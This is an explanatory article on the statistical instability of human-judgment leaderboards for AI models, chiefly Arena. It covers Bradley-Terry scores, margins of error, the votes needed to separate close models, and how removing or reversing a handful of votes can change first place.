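# Small-sample instability in human judgments used to rank and approve AI models

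## How are human judgments used to rank and approve AI models?

Companies that develop AI models rely partly on human judgments to rank them and to decide whether to release them. Tests with fixed answers work well enough for arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, but many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so someone has to read the responses and judge them. These judgments come in three main forms: public votes between two anonymous responses, ratings by a recruited panel, and expert opinions that inform a decision about release. All three depend on a sample of people, and usually on a sample of requests too, so a different sample might have led to a different result.

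The best-known public vote takes place on the website Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. The research group LMSYS opened it in spring 2023, and *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gave a first ranking of nine models from about 4,700 votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on its text leaderboard alone. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, and the company behind it has reached $100 million in annualized revenue from paid evaluations. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by these scores (Willison, 2025).

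A recruited panel is smaller and more controlled. A developer or research group chooses the people who judge the outputs, called raters, and gives them a set of prompts, or requests for the models to answer. NVIDIA describes a tool that shows raters a driving clip, a question about it and answers from two unnamed models. Raters choose one of five options, ranging from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, or they mark both as bad or skip the pair. Developers use panels to compare versions of a model, collect training data and judge whether responses are harmful.

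Before releasing a model, a developer may also ask outside specialists or its own staff whether the model can do something dangerous, or whether its safeguards are good enough. The managers who decide whether to release it weigh these opinions alongside test results. Governments and customers rely on the opinions indirectly when they read the developer's safety report.

### From a prompt to a counted vote

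When a visitor to Arena enters a prompt, the site shows responses from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for the better response, and the site then reveals the models' names (Arena's *How It Works*). Visitors who can't decide may keep chatting before voting, or choose "tie" or "both are bad" (*Chatbot Arena*, the platform's 2024 methods paper). Only votes cast before the names appear affect the rankings, and the site draws two new models after every vote, even within the same chat (Arena's *FAQ*).

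Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes several filters that remove votes from the ranking. Arena limits the number of votes it counts on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops votes from conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (less than 4% of votes) and from users whose voting pattern looks arbitrary. It then gives less weight to battles that occur often, because popular and long-established models would otherwise dominate the calculation.

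Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a new model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. If those votes come from anonymous testing before the model's release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it collects enough new votes.

### Sampling error in a single comparison

Take 100 votes between models A and B, with no ties, of which A wins 58. If unlimited numbers of visitors voted, A's share would come out at some other figure, perhaps 55% or 49%. The gap between the share in the sample and that unknown figure is the sampling error. Nobody can know its size in a particular case, but its typical size depends on the number of votes in a known way. Statisticians call the typical size the standard error. For a share p from n independent votes it is

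√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.58 × 0.42/100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 48% to 68%. The "95%" describes the method: if someone repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh voters and built an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. This particular interval includes 50%, so the 100 votes leave open the possibility that B is the better model. And since n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many votes.

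### The Bradley-Terry model and the Arena scale

A leaderboard has to place hundreds of models in one order, though many pairs have never met. Arena does this with a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single strength, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

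P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Two AI models with equal strengths each have a one-half chance of winning a vote. Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change any of the chances, so the zero point is arbitrary. A computer fits the statistical model by searching for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

Solving the formula for the difference in scores gives a − b = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is A's win rate. A win rate of 58% therefore means a difference of ln(0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.323. Arena multiplies such differences by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, to convert them to a scale familiar from chess. A difference of 0.323 becomes a lead of about 56 points, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On this scale, the interval from the 100 votes above runs from A trailing by 12 points to A leading by 128.

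Rating leads add up. If A beats B 58% of the time and B beats C 58% of the time, the model puts A 112 points ahead of C and predicts that A would win 66% of their battles, even if the two never meet. Adding leads this way is a strong assumption, since A might be good at programming and C at poetry. *Chatbot Arena* partly addresses this problem by using "robust" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the formula only approximates how people vote.

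The formula allows only a win or a loss, so LMSYS counted a tie as half of each. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticizes Arena's rating method for not accounting for ties, which make up a notable portion of human comparisons. In mid-November 2026, the first-placed model had 4,273 votes in Arena's table with ties and 3,309 in the one without, so about 23% of its votes were ties. Counting ties as half a win pulls win rates toward 50%, which shrinks the gaps between scores. The first-placed model was 238 points above an early version of GPT-4 with ties included and 348 points above it without them. The order of the first eight models was the same in both tables.

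Arena did not start with Bradley-Terry. Until December 2023 it used the Elo system from chess in its "online" form, which updates the ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result).

The constant K sets how far one game can move a rating. With K at 32, a win over an equally rated opponent adds 16 points. Later games weigh more than earlier ones, and the same games in a different order produce different ratings. This suits chess because players improve and decline, and ratings can be updated without a central office recalculating everything at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update, which announced a change of rating method, argued that neither reason applies to Arena because the platform has the full record of votes and most models do not change over time. The team had seen considerable variability in the online ratings and had tried tuning K. It then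 settled on recalculating the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, which steadied the scores but produced intervals that were too wide.

Bradley-Terry uses all the votes together and ignores their order. Switching to it hardly changed the average ratings or the ranking, but it made the ratings more stable and gave better intervals. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the online score does not converge to a model's true strength, while the score from a joint fit does, if a true strength exists. Bradley-Terry also assumes that a model stays the same, so LMSYS began to list versions of commercial models separately, though a company can still change a hosted model without notice. Two versions of GPT-4 came out 49 points apart, at 1201 and 1152.

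The retirement speech therefore contributes slightly to two scores, each with an interval around it. Arena, then called LMArena, published the code that computes both. In mid-November 2026, Arena gave the leading model a score of 1526 ± 10, the second 1522 ± 5 on 20,779 votes, and the third 1511 ± 6. The leader's 4-point lead over the second means an expected win rate of 50.6%. Arena therefore publishes a rank spread next to each rank, showing the best and worst positions the model could hold given all the models' intervals. The leader's interval extends down to 1516. The second and third models' intervals extend above that, but the fourth's ends at 1513, so the leader's rank spread is first to third.

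### Few votes, few raters, few prompts

The ± margin on a leaderboard score shrinks as votes accumulate, so it is wider for models with few votes. New models are most affected. The November leader had 4,273 votes, while one older Anthropic model had 194,909. The number of votes needed to separate two models depends on how close their scores are.

Having few raters is a different problem, because votes from one person are not independent of each other. Someone who likes long answers will favor them in every vote. For example, four raters might cast 2,500 votes each, drawn from a population in which each person's rate of preferring A to B varies around the average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The formula for independent votes gives a standard error of half a percentage point for the 10,000 votes. But the average rate of four people drawn at random has a standard error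 of 10/√4, or 5 points, which is ten times as large. More votes from the same four people would not reduce it.

Datasets differ widely in how many conversations each user contributes. *Chatbot Arena* lists 338,704 conversations from 143 users in Anthropic HH, a collection of human preferences, or about 2,400 per user. Arena's own data in January 2024 held 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, fewer than three each. Anthropic's dataset is larger but a much weaker basis for conclusions about people in general.

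The same paper suggests how much the choice of rater can matter. Two graduate students at Berkeley judged a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They did not know which model had written which response, and they had time to check facts. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was 82.5% according to one student and 89.4% according to the other. Taken at face value, those are leads of about 270 and 370 Arena points, from the same prompts and responses. With only 160 battles, part of that gap may be chance. More battles would measure each student's win rate more precisely, but they would not show how a third student would have judged. Similarly, giving a pre-release panel of, say, a dozen experts a longer questionnaire would not show how other experts would have answered.

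A comparison can also use too few prompts. *Chatbot Arena* compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts per topic. It used an AI judge instead of human voters, so differences between raters did not affect the result. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations. Each figure is imprecise with only 30 prompts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. If a thousand raters all judged the same ten film prompts, they would firmly establish that the two models are nearly equal on films but learn nothing about programming.

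Arena has an advantage here over a fixed panel. Visitors bring their own prompts and most cast few votes, so the numbers of raters and prompts tend to grow with the number of votes.

### Instability and bias

All of these are forms of instability, meaning that a different sample of votes, raters or prompts would give a different answer, and larger samples would give answers that are closer together. Bias, by contrast, is an error in the same direction in every sample, so repeating the study does not reveal it because the results would be similar each time.

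Arena ran into two biases of this kind in 2026. In March it began to turn 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. In May its changelog reported that the resulting votes favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. More such votes would only have narrowed the intervals around distorted scores. Arena instead added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit, which estimates the advantage and removes it from the models' strengths. Arena could make this correction because it had noticed the biases and recorded the positions and companies involved.

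Bias in who votes is harder to correct for. *Chatbot Arena* anticipated in 2024 that voters would be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and that prompts typed into a chat page might not resemble professional use. It also acknowledged that the votes measured helpfulness but not safety. If nurses or accountants prefer different answers, collecting more votes from the same kind of visitor will not reveal the difference.

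## How many votes does it take to tell two models apart?

Even with the right voters, a leaderboard needs enough votes to tell two models apart. The number depends mainly on how closely matched the models are. About 300 votes are usually enough to detect that one model wins 58% of the time, but detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900.

### The margin around one score

Take a model that fights n battles against opponents of about its own strength. Assume that there are no ties, that the votes are independent and that the opponents' scores are known exactly. The model wins about half its battles, so its win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The score depends on the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as p, or four times as fast when p is 0.5. Their standard error is therefore 2/√n, and multiplying by 173.7 converts it to Arena points:

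standard error ≈ 347/√n.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 681/√n.

| Votes | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | ±21.5 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | ±12.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | ±6.8 |
| 30,000 | 2.0 | ±3.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | ±2.2 |

These figures are close to the margins Arena publishes for models with few votes. The formula gives ±10.4 for the mid-November leader, which had 4,273 votes, and ±4.7 for the second-ranked model, which had 20,779. Arena reported ±10 and ±5. On one of Arena's category leaderboards, the top-ranked model had only 605 votes and a margin of ±25, compared with ±28 from the formula. The third-ranked model on that leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from first to eleventh.

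The formula understates the uncertainty for models with very many votes. It gives ±1.5 for the older Anthropic model with 194,909 votes, while Arena reported ±3. The formula's assumptions probably explain the difference. The opponents' scores are also estimates, and Arena gives less weight to frequent battles. Lopsided battles provide less information, so the standard error against opponents 400 points weaker is 1.7 times as large for the same number of votes. Votes by the same rater or on the same prompt are also not fully independent.

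### The chance of detecting a real difference

A margin of error describes the uncertainty after the votes are collected, but someone planning a comparison needs to know how likely it is to detect a real difference. Suppose A's true win rate against B is 0.5 + δ, and a tester will declare a difference if the 95% interval excludes 50%. If the two models were equal, the tester would wrongly declare a difference 5% of the time, so this is a test at the 5% level.

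To pass the test, A's observed win rate has to land at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true rate lies exactly that far away, the observed rate falls short half the time, so the chance of success is only 50%. Raising it to 80% requires another 0.84 standard errors of distance. This means δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n, and solving for n gives

n = 2.8²/(4δ²) = 1.96/δ².

If the true win rate is 52%, δ is 0.02 and telling the models apart takes 4,900 votes. At 58%, δ is 0.08 and it takes about 306 votes. In mid-November, Arena's top-ranked model led the second by 4 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.6%. Confirming that lead would take more than 50,000 direct votes.

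Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, sets the target at 90% instead of 80%, which raises the constant from 1.96 to 2.63. Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models in Arena data, each with at least 200 non-tied votes. In the median pair, one model won 82% of the time, and 26 votes would have been enough to tell the two apart. But in six pairs, the stronger model won 60% of the time or less, and a typical pair in this group needed about 500 votes.

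The leading models of 2026 are all this close to one another. On Arena's table without ties, the first model was only 49 points ahead of the twentieth, which gives it an expected win rate of 57% against that model. Every pair among the top twenty would therefore be one of Lee's hard cases.

Lee advises testers to run a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and put the result into the formula. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, and the formula gives a required sample of 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that win rate is 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, 66 votes would be enough, and if it were 51%, the comparison would need about 26,000. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest difference worth detecting and plan for that. Lee correctly says that when a small comparison finds no difference, it means there were too few votes, not that the models are equal.

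### Ties and indirect comparisons

A tie doesn't help show which of two models is better. If a share t of votes are ties, a tester has to collect n/(1 − t) votes to get n decisive ones. At the leader's tie rate of 23%, getting the 4,900 decisive votes needed for a 52% win rate takes about 6,400 votes in total.

Counting each tie as half a win still requires n/(1 − t) votes. It pulls the expected win rate toward 50%, which raises the number of votes needed, but it also reduces the noise, because a half is closer to the average than a 0 or a 1. Lee calculates a steeper increase, from 186 votes to 300, for one of the harder pairs to tell apart in the Arena data. That calculation leaves out the reduction in noise, and including it gives about 235. Lee also found that the median tie rate was 11% across all pairs with enough votes, but 21% among the close pairs, which need the most votes.

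A ranking can fail when the tie rate is very high. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, ranked text classifiers using automatic comparisons instead of human votes. On one dataset, rounding the classifiers' outputs produced ties in 88% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry ranking was poor. On another, about two-thirds of comparisons were ties, but the order remained stable across random samples. By the formula above, the 88% tie rate multiplies the required number of comparisons by about eight, and the two-thirds rate multiplies it by about three.

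Even the top two models on a leaderboard may have few direct votes between them. In *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs*, Arvan examined the first two models in an early Arena dataset, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, which had met 321 times. GPT-4 won 37% of these battles, Claude-v1 won 30%, and 33% were ties. Arvan reported a statistically significant difference, with a p-value of 0.027 (the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equal), but warned against drawing a firm conclusion from so few votes. The warning was justified, because the test treated the two models' results as separate samples, although each win for one was a loss for the other. Counting each of the roughly 215 decisive votes once gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is not significant.

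The leaderboard also uses indirect evidence, from battles against other models. Suppose A and B never meet, and each has m votes against opponents whose scores are known. Both scores have errors, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 347/√m. Matching the precision of n direct votes takes 2n votes for each model, or 4n in total. The extra votes also help to place the opponents, but they are an inefficient way to settle one comparison. The table shows both effects for an 80% chance of detection.

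| True win rate in decisive votes | Lead (points) | Direct votes, no ties | Direct votes, 23% ties | Votes per model if they never meet, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 25,500 | 39,200 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,400 | 9,800 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,000 | 1,570 |
| 58% | 56 | 310 | 400 | 610 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 | 250 | 390 |

A platform can save some votes by choosing which models to compare. LMSYS simulated a rule that favored the pairs whose next vote would reduce uncertainty most. Random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate each pair's win rate to a given precision. But for the models' overall scores, random pairing needed only 5% more (17,200 votes against 16,400).

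### Why twenty close models are harder than two

A ranking of twenty models is correct only if all 19 neighboring pairs are in the right order. In mid-November, the top twenty models on Arena's main table spanned 39 points, so neighbors were about 2 points apart on average.

Suppose the true scores were evenly spaced 2 points apart and each model had 20,000 votes. The standard error would be about 2.5 points for each score and 3.5 points for the difference between two neighbors. The better model of a neighboring pair would come out ahead only 72% of the time, so on average about five of the 19 pairs would be in the wrong order. An 80% chance of detecting a single 2-point gap would require about 470,000 votes per model, more than twice as many as the older Anthropic model has ever received on the site.

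When many models have similar scores, the same margin leaves more uncertainty about rank. Arena's leader and its 24th-ranked model both had margins of ±10, but the leader's rank spread was first to third, while the 24th model's was 9th to 50th because dozens of models had scores close to its own.

Testing more pairs of models also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so even if all twenty were equally good, tests at the 5% level would find nine or ten differences on average. Keeping the chance of even one false difference below 5% requires a stricter threshold for each pair, and a simple correction multiplies the votes needed by about 2.6. LMSYS acknowledged that a formal guarantee for its approximate ranks requires such a correction, which widens the intervals.

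Arena's rule for rank spreads separates two models only when their intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than an ordinary test of the difference between them. If both models have margins of ±5, they must be more than 10 points apart under Arena's rule, but only about 7 under the ordinary test.

A larger leaderboard is also more sensitive to who votes. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared rankings of six models by crowd workers and by screened experts who had judged the same responses. The two rankings were identical. But switching groups moved the models' win rates by about 2 percentage points, and when Jha resampled the data, at least one model changed place 28% of the time. Jha estimated that this chance would rise to 86% with ten models and 99.97% with twenty, if they covered the same range of win rates. These estimates are extrapolations from six models, and some of the 2-point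 shift may be chance. More votes would not remove the part that reflects a real difference between the groups.

### When does a ranking settle?

Researchers can test a ranking's stability by drawing random subsets of the data, ranking the models again and comparing the result with the full ranking. A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. In the form that *SWE-ABS* (2026), a study of coding benchmarks, uses,

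ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(k(k² − 1)),

where k is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings have a ρ of 1 and reversed rankings have a ρ of −1.

Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) used this measure to study text-to-speech systems in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*. They prepared 5,357 sentences in ten Indian languages and recruited 1,915 native speakers, who first had to pass a listening test and then explain their choices in a second test. Raters heard the same sentence from two unnamed systems and chose one of the systems, "both good" or "both bad". They then answered questions about details such as pronunciation and liveliness, and could no longer change their choice. The researchers collected more than 120,000 comparisons and used a Bradley-Terry model to rank the seven systems.

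The researchers then checked how few raters would have produced nearly the same order. ρ reached 0.95 at around 100 raters with seven systems and about 200 with five. The scores were still imprecise with that many raters. Their 95% intervals averaged 21 points wide with seven systems and 17 with five, whereas margins in the full results were mostly ±2 to ±4. With 200 raters, about 1,000 different sentences were enough to settle the order of five or seven systems, and adding more mainly narrowed the intervals.

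The order settles before the scores because an error changes the order only if it is larger than the gap between two systems. In this study most gaps were large. The first system led the second by 72 points, and the seven systems spanned 323 points, an average gap of 54. The second and third were only 5 points apart, and even the full dataset did not separate them. A hundred or two hundred raters would therefore be far too few to rank Arena's top twenty models, where the average gap is 2 points.

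The threshold, a ρ of 0.95, is probably part of the reason five systems needed more raters than seven. Swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.96 with seven systems but to 0.90 with five, so the threshold allows one such swap among seven systems and none among five.

Other subsampling studies show that the spacing of the models matters. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks AI systems that act as judges and uses no human votes. Its rankings from half the data matched the full ranking with a ρ above 0.98 in all three subject areas. With a tenth of the data, ρ fell to 0.786 in biomedicine, where the middle of the ranking was most crowded. The agreement at 50% is partly automatic, because the full ranking includes the same half of the data.

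*A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used simulation to plan a listening test of 24 systems. In the simulation, at least 80 participants making 30 comparisons each gave a 90% chance of recovering the ranking. Those 2,400 comparisons amount to about 200 per system, since each comparison involves two systems. On Arena's scale, 200 comparisons per system would leave a margin of error of ±48 points. The result can only hold if the systems are much further apart than Arena's leaders, or if recovering the ranking is loosely defined.

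### High correlation with an unsettled first place

Rank correlation (ρ) weights every position equally, so swapping the first and second models lowers it exactly as much as swapping the last two. The effect shrinks as the list grows. Swapping the top two of twenty models leaves ρ at 0.998, and on Arena's full list of 427 models, ρ would stay above 0.999999. The correlation stays high because of large differences between strong and weak models, which a few votes can detect. First place usually depends on a much smaller difference.

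*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) measured how stable expert rankings of images were, both overall and in the top ten, when one of five annotators was left out. For rankings based on pairwise choices, the average rank correlation (ρ) was 0.975, but the top ten overlapped by only 86% on average, so one or two of the ten images typically changed. For rankings based on individual ratings, ρ was 0.953 and the overlap was 71%.

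The share of subsets in which the same model comes first therefore shows how stable first place is. But this tests only random losses of data, and removing deliberately chosen votes is much more disruptive. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes in this way can change Arena's top model.

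## How easily does the top of the Arena leaderboard change?

In one dataset from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, removing two of the 57,477 votes changes which model comes first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found those two votes by searching for the ones that mattered most (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). When they instead removed a random 1% of the votes, or about 575, the leader stayed first in 77% of trials. Both results occurred mainly because the top two models were almost exactly tied.

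### How the search works

Testing every possible pair of votes would mean fitting the Bradley-Terry model about 1.65 billion times, and larger sets would take far longer. Huang and colleagues avoid this with an approximation that Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed for economic studies in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020).

The method first fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. It then takes two competitors, one in the top group and one outside it, and estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between their scores. It removes the votes that contribute most, refits the model to the remaining votes and checks whether the order has reversed. It starts with the pair whose scores are closest and stops at the first reversal. With about 50,000 votes, this takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

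Because of the second fit, every reported reversal is certain. The search can still miss smaller sets of votes, since votes that have little effect individually may have a large effect together. Each count is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number of votes needed for a reversal.

A simplified formula shows which votes have the most influence. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, removing one vote changes a model's Bradley-Terry strength by about

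−(y − p)/Σp(1 − p),

where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the chance of winning that the fit gave the model, and the sum runs over all the model's battles. For a model with 3,000 battles and a typical win chance of 75%, the sum is about 560. Removing a loss to a weak opponent, which the model had a 90% chance of beating, raises its strength by 0.9/560, or about 0.28 Arena points. Removing a loss to an equal opponent raises it by only 0.16 points. The most influential votes are upsets, but no single vote can move such a model by even a third of a point.

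### What the search found

Huang and colleagues applied the search to several AI leaderboards and, for comparison, to two sports. Vision Arena ranks models on questions about images, Webdev Arena ranks them on building web pages and small applications, and Search Arena ranks models that search the web. MT-bench is a set of 80 prompts written to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and its 58 human raters were mostly graduate students.

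| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Other positions in the Chatbot Arena data were also unstable. One vote was enough to change which models made the top ten or the top twenty, and three votes were enough to change the top five. Changing the top three took 29 votes.

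In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a conclusion is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data reverses it. Only MT-bench and tennis pass by that rule.

### The two decisive votes

The leader was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and a version from January 2024 came second. Both removed votes were losses by the January version to much weaker models. (The paper is inconsistent about which version led, but only this order fits the removed votes.)

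In one battle, a user asked how to write Python classes that other people could install with pip. The January version gave full instructions with code. The user preferred a shorter answer from Vicuna-13b, a small open model, although the answer broke off mid-word. In the other, a student wanted challenging C++ projects to list on a CV. The January version's suggestions included a compiler and a memory allocator. The student chose a list from the 45th-ranked model, StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Most of the projects on that list were AI applications with little connection to C++.

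Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, compare the answers, and it judged GPT-4's response clearly better both times. They suggest that the votes are outliers, which may be right, but the search would have found votes like these either way. The Bradley-Terry fit ignores the responses' content, and a strong model's losses to weak ones have the most influence on its score. The November version has probably lost to weak models too, and removing a couple of those losses would have put it back in front. Cleaning the data fairly would mean removing doubtful votes against both models.

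### How small was the lead?

The random removals show roughly how large the lead was. Removing a random 1% of the votes typically moves the gap between two models by about a tenth of the gap's standard error. Since this reversed the order in 23% of trials, the lead must have been about 0.07 standard errors. The trials that removed only 0.1% of the votes imply nearly the same lead, as the leader stayed first in 97% of them. A lead this small, which would be less than one point if the standard error was 10 points, gives almost no reason to think that the leader was the better model.

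In the other datasets, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials that each removed a random 1% of the data. This is only weak evidence that its lead is stable, because a model leading by only 0.3 standard errors would usually pass the same test.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on the small gap between the top two models. When they excluded every battle involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes instead of 2 to change the leader. When they excluded the second to fifth models, they had to remove 63. The original number was so low mostly because the runner-up was so close, but 63 votes are still only about 0.1% of the dataset.

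### Worst cases and standard errors

Computing a standard error and removing the most influential votes are different tests, but Broderick and colleagues show that both results depend on the same noise, σ. The standard error from N data points is σ/√N. Removing the most influential share α of the data moves the estimate by about σ × T, where T depends on α and on how the influence is distributed. Unlike the standard error, T does not shrink as N grows. For the most influential 1% of the data, T is 0.0266 if the influences follow a normal distribution.

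A lead is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96σ/√N, and it survives removing the 1% of data points that favor it most if it exceeds 0.0266σ. The two thresholds are equal at about 5,400 data points. With 57,477, a lead would need to be about 6.4 standard errors to survive the removal. The removal test therefore becomes much stricter than the significance test as a leaderboard gathers more data, and a statistically significant lead can fail it.

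Broderick and colleagues prove that T is never more than √(α(1 − α)), so removing m data points can move an estimate by at most about √m standard errors. For two votes the limit is 1.41 standard errors, which is below the 1.96 required for significance. If removing two votes changes the leader of Chatbot Arena, the lead was therefore never statistically significant, and an ordinary confidence interval around the gap would have shown this without a search for which votes to remove.

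The search is more useful when the standard error makes a result look reliable. In a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, Broderick and colleagues found that the estimated effect on business profit was negative but not significant. Removing one household made the estimate positive, and removing 15 made it significant as well. One household can have a very large profit or loss, whereas a vote is only a win, a loss or a tie, so removing a few votes is less likely to reverse a leaderboard result so completely.

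Arena's own filters don't remove votes at random, but they also don't target votes to hurt a particular model. Changing the filters should therefore have an effect somewhere between that of random removals and that of worst-case removals. Neither test measures this effect.

### Are expert raters the reason MT-bench is robust?

Huang and colleagues suggest that the MT-bench ranking is more stable because experts judged carefully designed prompts, but their results leave room for other explanations. When an AI judge replaced the experts on MT-bench, changing first place still took 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.7%. The tennis data, which involve no raters, also pass the 1% rule.

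MT-bench compares only six models, while the Chatbot Arena dataset has 64. With fewer models, the gaps between them are likely to be wider, which makes their order harder to reverse however good the raters are.

Having few models also raises the percentage directly. In MT-bench, each model takes part in about a third of all votes, or roughly 1,100. If MT-bench had 64 models and the same number of votes per model, it would contain about 35,800 votes. If changing first place still took 92 removals, they would be 0.26% of the votes instead of 2.7%, and MT-bench would fail the 1% rule as well. Expert raters and better prompts may help, but this comparison can't show by how much, which would take a study in which experts and ordinary visitors judge the same closely matched models.

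### Does the result apply to the current leaderboard?

The dataset is an old release, and its models are long out of date. In October 2026, Arena was adding versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to its boards. Its text leaderboard has 9.2 million votes, about 160 times as many as the study used. Arena releases only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can't repeat the search on all the votes behind the current ranking.

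The mid-November leader had 4,273 votes and a 4-point lead. By the formula above, removing one of its wins over an equally strong opponent would lower its score by about 0.08 points, so as a rough estimate, removing 50 such wins would erase the lead. Those 50 votes are 0.0005% of all votes on the leaderboard but 1.2% of the leader's own. The second percentage is more informative because most of the nine million votes are about other models. A leaderboard can look more fragile by the first measure simply because it has added models.

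### Reversing and adding votes

Votes can be wrong or missing as well as superfluous. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the search to cover removing, reversing and adding votes, with changes to at most 5% of each dataset.

| Dataset | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
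|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 |

Reversing a vote removes it and adds the opposite one, so it should have about twice the effect of a removal when the models are evenly matched. The Vision Arena and MT-bench results fit this exactly, but the Webdev Arena figure of 179 removals doesn't. If 12 reversals are enough, about 24 removals should be too, and Huang and colleagues did find a set of 18. The figure of 179 probably reflects a weakness in the search. It would also have made Webdev Arena look robust by the 1% rule, which is a good reason to distrust a "robust" result from either method.

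Adding nine votes also changed the leader in the Chatbot Arena data. The search found no additions that changed the leader in Vision Arena, Webdev Arena or MT-bench. This too is probably a limit of the search, since a few dozen extra losses for the leader should have much the same effect as 12 reversals.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues then required the lower-ranked model to overtake its neighbor by enough that their 95% intervals no longer overlapped. This harder target took 13 times as many changes on average. Between 22nd and 23rd place in the Chatbot Arena data, it took 19 removals instead of 2. The researchers chose the boundary in each dataset that looked easiest to cross, so most others are probably harder to cross.

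The ranking as a whole was much more stable than any single place in it. Reversing thirty well-chosen judgments in the Chatbot Arena data changed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 model pairs. This lowered Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in the opposite order, from 1 to about 0.985. Thirty random changes had almost no effect.

Retiring a model can be more disruptive. Removing the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data eliminated 6.2% of the votes and changed the ranks of 28 other models, one by ten places. Losing 6% of the votes at random would also change some ranks in such a crowded ranking, so the retirement itself explains only part of this. But platforms do retire models, and the remaining models' scores are then based on a different set of opponents.

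### Careless voters

Some visitors may vote without reading either answer. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated this in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, using the same 57,477 votes. They treated the original ranking as correct, replaced some votes with random ones and followed three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
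| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5% but rose five at 10%, which suggests that chance decided the direction. None of the three was near the top, and together they appeared in less than 10% of the battles, so we can learn little about first place from this result. Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes are careless.

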